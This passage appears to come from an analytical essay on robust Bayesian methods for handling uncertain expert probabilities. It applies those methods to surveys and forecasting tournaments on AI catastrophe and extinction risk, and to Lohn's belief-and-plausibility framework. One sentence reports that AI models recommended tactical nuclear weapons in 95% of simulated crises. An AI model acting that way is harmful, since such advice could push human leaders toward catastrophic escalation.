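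σ² g(θ) g(φ) exp(−(θ − φ)² / (2vb))

Here σ controls how far f can stray from g, and b controls how smooth f is. σ, b, m and v are all uncertain. When the expert gives a probability for an interval, she gives the area under f over that interval. These areas are also normally distributed, so the analyst can update with standard formulas. The analyst then simulates many curves from the posterior and discards any that drop below zero. The average of the remaining curves is the best estimate of the expert's density, and their spread measures the uncertainty about it that remains after her answers.

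To allow for inexact answers, the analyst treats each probability the expert states as her true probability plus an error. The error can be normal, with a standard deviation that the analyst and the expert agree on, or uniform up to some maximum, which suits rounding. Daneshkhah and colleagues prefer this approach to lower and upper probabilities, partly because an expert may feel that the middle of a range describes her belief better than its ends.

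For a single yes-or-no harm, the model changes little. Suppose the expert says 2% and the error has a standard deviation of one point. Her true probability is above the 5% threshold only if the error was more than three standard deviations. If the analyst has no other information about her beliefs, the chance of that is about 0.1%. The decision depends on the average, which stays close to 2%, so the analyst declines. The model is more useful for a continuous quantity, where the analyst can use it to choose which parts of the curve to ask about next.

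It seems to understate the uncertainty in the tails, however. Because the covariance is proportional to g(θ)g(φ), the standard deviation of any event's probability, before the expert's answers are taken into account, is at most σ times the event's probability under g. If g is the normal prior used earlier, the probability that θ is above 4.5 is 0.12%, so with σ = 0.5 the standard deviation is at most 0.06 percentage points. The Cauchy prior also fits the expert's median and quartiles, but it gives this event a probability of 7%, which is more than a hundred standard deviations higher. Oakley and O'Hagan suggest using a t distribution for g to get heavier tails, but the analyst then has to decide how heavy they should be, which was the original difficulty.

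*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) applies the same approach to questions about observable data instead of parameters. The expert gives probabilities for categories of data, and the analyst looks for the prior within a chosen family that best explains them, treating the answers as uncertain. The last step checks how well the fitted prior reproduces the expert's answers. A large mismatch suggests that the tolerance should be larger, but it doesn't show whether the expert's answers or the chosen family caused it. All these models describe the expert's beliefs, so they can fit her answers perfectly even when her beliefs are badly calibrated.

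### Learning the tolerance from data

Watson and Holmes call the choice of radius for a Kullback–Leibler ball an open problem. One of their rough guides is to consider radii up to the point where 99% of the probability is on 1% of the simulated outcomes, which is a radius of about 4.5. But a radius of 3.9 is already enough to raise the expert's 2% to 100%. They also mention a 1989 proposal by McCulloch that expresses a divergence as the difference between a fair coin and a biased one. On this scale, the radius of 0.039, which allows 2% to become 7%, corresponds to a coin that lands heads about 64% of the time. The comparison makes the radius easier to interpret, but it is still hard to say whether an expert's error is that large.

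Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, object that drawing a neighborhood around a finished analysis may be partly ad hoc. They would build the extra uncertainty into the model from the start and let the data determine the neighborhood's size. This is attractive when data are plentiful, but they are usually scarce when the prior comes from an expert.

In the bulk-calibrated sets of Chen and colleagues, past data determine the bounded region in which contamination can occur, but not its share, ε. Chen and colleagues state that the true share cannot be identified from the training data alone, because it depends on how the future will differ from the past. They therefore choose ε by validation. In one experiment, they predict house prices in the west of California from data on the east. They hold out one block of the eastern data at a time and pick the settings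 that best predict the held-out blocks. The average error in the west was 13% lower than that of the best competing method. The approach works if the differences among eastern blocks resemble the difference between east and west.

Validating ε on an expert's past forecasts adds nothing for a repeated choice like the precaution, because the analyst can decide directly from how often the harms happened. Suppose the expert gave a probability of 2% to each of many past harms, all with the same losses. Under gamma-minimax, any ε below 0.031 means declining the precaution every time, at a loss of 20 for each harm that happened. Any larger ε means taking the precaution every time, at a loss of 1 each time. The larger ε therefore gives a lower total loss exactly when more than 5% of the harms happened.

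Data can also show that a set is too small. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) develops checks for conflict between a density-ratio set and the data. A simple version works for any set. Suppose the company runs ten similar but independent systems, the expert gives each a 2% chance of a breach this year, and intruders breach three of them. The chance of three or more breaches is about 0.1% at her 2% and only 2.7% at 6.9%, the highest probability in the contamination set with ε = 0.05. The analyst should then doubt the whole set, not just the 2%. If there are no breaches, the analyst learns little, because that outcome was likely under every prior in the set.

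### Errors from several sources

The expert may misreport her belief, and the belief may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues combine two such errors, a poor fit to past data and a change in conditions afterward, into one tolerance. In the simplest case, contaminations of size ε₁ and ε₂ combine to

ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂

which is the chance that at least one of two independent faults occurs. If each error has a tolerance of 0.02, the total is 0.0396. Each error alone leaves the decision to decline unchanged, but together they exceed the break-even tolerance of 0.031. Total variation gives a similar result, because the two tolerances add to at most 0.04. Density-ratio factors multiply, so two errors of up to a factor of two allow a factor of four, well above the break-even factor of 2.6. An analyst who tests one source of error at a time can therefore conclude wrongly that the decision is safe.

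### The regress objection

None of these methods removes the objection that the tolerance is itself a judgment, as open to doubt as the 2%. Daneshkhah and colleagues raise this objection against lower and upper probabilities, but it applies equally to their own alternative, because someone must choose the size of the noise.

The objection is serious for rare harms, because the answer is about as sensitive to the tolerance as it was to the prior, and nobody knows either precisely. Under contamination, the largest expected loss from declining is 0.4 + 19.6ε. If ε is wrong by 0.01, this loss changes by 0.196, which is about how much the expected loss changes if the expert's 2% is wrong by one percentage point.

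An analyst who can give only a range for the tolerance ε can still use a single set of priors rather than an endless series of sets. If ε could be anything from 0.03 to 0.07, every prior that this allows is already in the set for 0.07. If the analyst instead puts probabilities on the values of ε, the average of the largest expected losses depends only on the mean of ε, because the formula is linear in ε. The analyst still has to judge the upper limit in the first case and the mean in the second.

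A better reply is to report the break-even tolerance. For the 2% estimate, this is a contamination of 0.031, so the decision depends on whether there is more than a 1 in 33 chance that the expert has missed something that makes the harm certain. If what she missed would make the harm only 50% likely, the threshold is 1 in 16. An engineer may be able to judge whether the chance is above the threshold without being able to say whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

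The choice depends on which errors the analyst is worried about. The spread of repeated answers (0.01), the difference between two forms (0.017) and the layout effect in the Olympic medals question (0.027) are all below the total-variation break-even of 0.03. So the analyst can decline if the only worry is that the expert misreports her belief, provided these errors don't occur together. If the belief itself may be wrong, the 0.036 from the example of mistaken harms is too large to justify declining, and so is a factor of 8.1 like the one between the two groups in the tournament.

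The break-even tolerance also depends on the kind of error the set allows. Watson and Holmes use a fictitious example from the medical literature to compare public funding for a vaccine with leaving patients to seek treatment when they fall ill. Not funding the vaccine has a slightly lower expected loss but a greater risk of very high costs. With a Kullback–Leibler ball, whose worst case shifts probability toward the worst outcomes, vaccination has the smaller worst-case expected loss even at a very small radius. When Watson and Holmes instead change the model at random, vaccination is never more likely to be the better choice, even when the changes are large. An analyst who reports a break-even tolerance for this decision therefore also has to argue that the model is likely to understate the probability of the worst outcomes.

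## What experts have said about AI risk and how far it can be trusted

The AI specialists and generalist forecasters in the tournament mentioned earlier gave very different probabilities of extinction in answer to the same question. Other researchers have asked AI experts about different outcomes and dates, and the answers ranged from well under 1% to more than 20%. The forecasts from these exercises that can now be scored show that most forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, but this is only weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

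### The tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others. Forecasters can't be paid after an extinction they correctly predicted, so for distant outcomes the organizers rewarded them for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

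Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. About 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI, and the medians were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
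| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's view. They point out that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first finding could also be explained by participants sincerely thinking that the danger begins only when AI is much more powerful.

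Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, initially gave a median probability of about 25% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave about 0.1%. The concerned group spent a median of 31 hours on the project and finished at 20%, while the skeptics spent 80 hours and finished at 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so these numbers show how far apart informed people can be, not what experts typically believe.

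### Surveys that asked something else

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, which since 2016 have questioned researchers who published at leading AI venues. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents. One question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question has no deadline, and it includes outcomes in which humanity survives under the permanent control of machines.

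AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers and the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%.

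*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in the autumn of 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. From a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts rated those they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming that organizations and governments took no new measures, the experts on average gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

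These numbers are far above the tournament's 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but they use a threshold of one million people, while the tournament's is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. Saeri and colleagues say this difference makes the comparison difficult. They also warn against adding up the 24 risks, because one disaster could count under several of them.

The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with superforecasters. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimates for such a catastrophe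 caused by AI were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 for a similar outcome. Different people answered, so the lower numbers do not show that experts have become less worried.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert also gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe by 2030 from a single kind of risk, defined by the same financial threshold but a far higher death toll. The intangible harms may explain some of the difference, but the two groups also seem to disagree.

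| Who answered | What had to happen | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | No date | 10% (median) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
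| Panel experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 5% (median) |

People often quote all five of these as estimates of "AI risk", but only the first row concerns extinction alone. An analyst who treats them as estimates of the same probability would greatly overstate how much the experts disagree about extinction.

### How much the form of the question matters

The tournament's organizers also surveyed the public about the probability of human extinction. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million among others who answered with odds after seeing examples of events with very low probabilities. These medians differ by a factor of about 750,000, compared with a factor of eight between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters. Earlier experiments on response scales found the same kind of effect, but it was much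 smaller.

The odds format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. More importantly, nobody ran this test on the experts, though it would be cheap to do. People who work with small probabilities may be much less sensitive to the format, and the tournament's participants had months to think. It would be wrong to conclude that an expert's 3% could just as easily have been one in ten million, or to assume that experts are immune to the effect.

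AI researchers' forecasts on a related subject, the automation of human work, are sensitive to wording. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, yet the answers are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the survey team attributes part of the gap to differences in definition and framing but is unsure why it is so large.

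Earlier estimates can also influence people. The background material for the tournament's question on AI extinction listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is close to that, unlike the superforecasters' 0.38%. The background material may not be the reason, since many of the experts probably already knew the earlier estimates.

### Who answers, and how far they disagree

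About 42% of the experts in the tournament and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. This difference could have raised the experts' median estimate of the risk. But people who study AI risk closely may become worried and then join others who are worried, in which case excluding them would bias the median downward.

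The surveys of researchers sample a broader population, but few of those invited reply. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). Of those who answered a version of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower probability, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

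Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through the two of their four recruitment channels that they could track, and 20% completed the survey. Other experts nominated themselves, and each judged only the risks in their own field, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the discussion began, when asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers of 2023.

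A median also doesn't show how much a group disagrees. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, a factor of 48. That range is much wider than the gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the 2024 researcher survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no consensus to trust.

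Each expert is also unsure of their own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its members' forecasts to disagreement between members and about half to each member's own uncertainty. A set of priors that covers only the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out a lot of what they believe.

### Forecasts that can now be scored

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts from 2022. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and on all four AI did better than most participants expected:

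| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be about 0.2% by the experts' estimates and 0.003% by the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so they were not independent. If they always occurred together, the probabilities would be 8.6% and 2.3%. The results therefore favor the AI experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between about 4 and 65, although both groups underestimated the pace of progress.

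But on all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. Those rules do well when many questions are about unlikely events that don't happen. Participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

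The same pattern has continued. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel's experts had earlier given a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040, and AI helped solve one in 2026.

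Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 in its own survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

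Scoring forecasts early tends to exaggerate how often they were too slow. A forecast that AI won't do something until 2040 turns out wrong as soon as AI does it before then, but a forecast that AI will do it by 2030 can't turn out wrong until 2030. Forecasts that were too slow therefore make up a larger share of the failures so far than they would in a final count.

### What short-range scores can show about extinction

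An estimate of extinction risk depends on how fast AI will advance and on how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone. Benchmarks test only beliefs about speed. The panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and 5% with no assumption about speed. An expert with these views who became certain of rapid progress would therefore double her estimate from 5% to 10%, and benchmark results could hardly justify a larger increase.

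In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they assumed that AI would become generally intelligent or transform the economy by 2070. Their low estimates therefore seem to rest partly on an expectation of slow AI progress, which has so far been wrong. Even when they assumed fast progress, their median was below the AI experts' 3%, and no forecasts that bear on the remaining difference have been scored yet.

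The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so it gives little guidance about whose views on those risks to trust. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term risks, because with only 38 questions and groups of nearly equal accuracy, it would have been hard to identify the better forecasters.

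Another way to test experts' forecasts is to look at smaller harms. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that we can't satisfactorily check a forecast of everyone's death by waiting for the outcome, but we can observe smaller losses of money and life, which might tell us something about larger ones. Many people will live to see the answer to the panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion. If such events turn out to be much more common than experts expected, that would be some reason to raise the estimates for larger disasters. How much to raise them would depend on how quickly AI disasters become rarer as they become larger, which nobody knows. Extinction might also happen without a series of smaller disasters first.

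AI models now make these forecasts too. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with the human experts' 2%. The models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One reason to take them seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July on a benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. That record has the same limits as a person's. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we still need to learn how the models' success declines as questions become less like the traditional ones.

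### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against relying on these estimates in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability should be able to justify that probability to those who reasonably reject it. Private decision makers have no such duty, and they accept that companies may find the forecasts helpful.

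They then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to point to the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, but extinction caused by AI has no such precedents. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. For asteroids, physics connects the size of an impact to its effects, and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on technology and politics.

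Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecaster's own record cannot help either. A record in elections or geopolitics may not carry over to AI. They add that scores are barely affected when people overstate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first would need on the order of a trillion events to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

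This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the trillion events are needed only to average out luck on events where the two forecasters are equally good. If both forecast the same events, that luck cancels and about 80,000 events are enough. Of these, only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% help tell the forecasters apart. Checking calibration directly can take even fewer events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas the chance of that would be only 5% if 1% were right. A habit of overstating small risks can therefore be detected, though slowly. The objection about similarity is stronger, because nobody can assemble 300 events that resemble extinction caused by AI.

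Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The figures on selection suggest that this concern is fair. Their argument about incentives is less convincing. They expect unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that happens. But the score rewards people for reporting their mean, as they say in a footnote. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%. That is also the correct number to use for minimizing expected loss, so it is not inflated for the purpose of making a decision.

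They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They republished the essay in Normal Tech in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

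One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about the probability of something without precedent. The reader suggested that policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable default for most laws, but here it assumes that allowing development imposes no risk on people who never agreed to it. Like the person deciding about the precaution, a government that ignores every estimate still acts as if the risk were below or above some threshold.

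Another reply is that rough numbers may be good enough. A reader of Hanania's essay remarked that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response: reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This argument works only if every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold for acting. Narayanan and Kapoor compare 1% with 0.01%, and the threshold for a very costly policy could easily lie between them.

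The most practical difficulty with a single probability of doom is that policymakers can't learn from it how much a policy would change the risk. Some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to regulate AI, as another of Hanania's readers observed, and then their optimism is no argument against regulation. Saeri and colleagues asked for separate estimates with and without "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, and the average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with the measures. But they deliberately kept the description of those measures short, so the experts may have imagined different policies, and it is unclear which one would bring the probability down to 12%.

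## Robust methods applied to expert estimates of AI risk

A policymaker who hears that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% cannot tell how much evidence is behind the number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts also rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and, separately, against one. In one of Lohn's examples, the 20% becomes a range from 6% to 76%, the same range that contamination gives at a tolerance of 0.7. Models that break AI risk into steps usually average over experts' uncertainty instead of keeping a range. Neither approach settles what to do. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk of extinction exceeds 1%, the estimates from the tournament's AI experts (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) support opposite choices, and either estimate could be wrong by enough to reverse the choice it supports.

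### Belief and plausibility

Lohn explains the idea with the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so her belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides can have a star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If she has to give a probability, she might say 33%, because a third of the sides she has seen have a star.

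The terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Lohn writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief is C and, because the three numbers add up to one, plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

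Unlike probabilities, beliefs in a claim and its negation need not add up to 100%. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This supports an 80% belief in his guilt but gives no reason to think him innocent, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man. The other 20% is ignorance rather than belief in his innocence, so the plausibility of his guilt is 100%.

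Lohn argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophes is ignorance, not randomness. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency was measured, but nobody knows how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI. A single probability doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. Lohn's approach uses three numbers: belief that a catastrophe will happen, belief that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case a catastrophe is not very plausible, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case there is hardly any evidence either way and its plausibility is 99.7%. To find out which, Lohn recommends also asking experts how certain they are that it will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

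The answers could change how we understand disagreements. In the project that brought together people who disagreed about AI, the skeptics initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn notes that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Based on the groups' arguments, Lohn thinks they probably also disagree about the evidence for it.

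These examples convert triplets to probabilities with the formula C/(C + N), which divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. This gives the die a 33% chance of a star, as if the unseen sides were like the ones she has seen. However, a footnote in the brief describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)". Splitting the ignorance evenly would give a 1/6 + 1/4 = 42% chance.

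That is reasonable for a die but matters a great deal when nearly all the weight is on ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. The formula gives 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned group, so the groups differ by a factor of two instead of 250. It also gives 100% for anyone who has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. Asking for a triplet is useful, but an analyst who needs a probability still has to decide what to assume about the ignorance.

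### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The combined result depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%. If they assign all of it to no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts then agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, the weight on which they contradict each other.

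Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one, so belief is 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Lohn also works out a case where the remaining 85% and 80% are assigned entirely to ignorance, and another where the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable.

| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
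|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two opinions can support a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the rule used. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming and says that no rule is always preferable.

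The combined estimate of 4.2% is lower than either expert's number. Lohn explains this by saying that both experts independently provide evidence against a catastrophe. But an estimate of 15% reflects evidence against a catastrophe only if the expert started above 15%. Dempster's rule gives the same answer here as Bayes' theorem with a 50% prior, which few people would accept for an AI catastrophe. If both experts had started from 10%, each would have found evidence for a catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 28%.

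Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten experts have read the same articles, each says 20%, and the analyst considers each 30% reliable. One expert's estimate alone gives a belief of 6% and a plausibility of 76%. Combining all ten with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 6.3% and a plausibility of 11%, although the analyst has learned nothing from the other nine. With fifty such experts, both numbers fall to about 0.002%. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so applying the rule to a survey could produce a very misleading result.

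For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's numbers to a power, multiplies them together and rescales the results. With two equally weighted experts, the power is one half. The triplets for the two experts at 30% reliability, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], then combine to about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], so agreement no longer reduces ignorance. Lohn prefers this to averaging because of a property called external Bayesianity, which means that pooling experts' probabilities and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each expert's probabilities and then pooling. The brief describes the property as not depending on the order in which the analyst combines experts, but that seems wrong, since ordinary averaging also gives the same answer in either order in Lohn's own example of three experts. External Bayesianity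 is still a good reason to prefer logarithmic pooling, though averaging gives almost the same numbers for these triplets.

### Discounting an expert is contamination

To allow for an unreliable expert, Lohn multiplies C and N by the expert's reliability and assigns the rest to ignorance. At 30% reliability, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], so the belief in C is 6% and its plausibility is 76%.

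A contamination set around 20% with ε = 0.7 has a lower probability of 0.3 × 20% = 6% and an upper probability of 6% + 70% = 76%. The match is exact because both methods assume that the expert's answer is worthless with probability 0.7 and leave open what is true in that case. For a yes-or-no event, any triplet in which C and N are not both zero is a contamination set with elicited probability C/(C + N) and tolerance I. Lohn's formula therefore recovers the elicited probability. For the die, that probability is 33% and the tolerance is 0.5, so the range is 17% to 67%.

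Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after combining conflicting evidence. But they are for a single discounted expert, so all known results about contamination sets apply. For instance, the set extends much further above a low estimate than below it. Discounting a stated 0.38% at 30% reliability gives a range from 0.1% to 70%, and discounting 3% gives 0.9% to 71%, so the upper limit hardly depends on the expert's estimate.

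Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but a plausibility of 70% can come entirely from distrusting the expert, in which case it is no evidence that the danger is real. The brief gives no rule for choosing an action when belief is low and plausibility is high, so a policymaker would still need something like gamma-minimax or an average.

### What quantitative risk models do with experts' uncertainty

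Lohn had not yet seen anyone use belief and plausibility for AI risk. The more common approach is to break the risk into steps and ask experts about each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues have applied it mainly to cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. For example, 100 groups that each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would be expected to cause $20 million of damage a year.

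Experts first help estimate these quantities for attackers without AI. They then estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They follow the IDEA protocol, including its four-step question. The researchers fit a distribution to each answer and run a simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. Using one expert per run preserves connections between an expert's answers, such as pessimism about every step.

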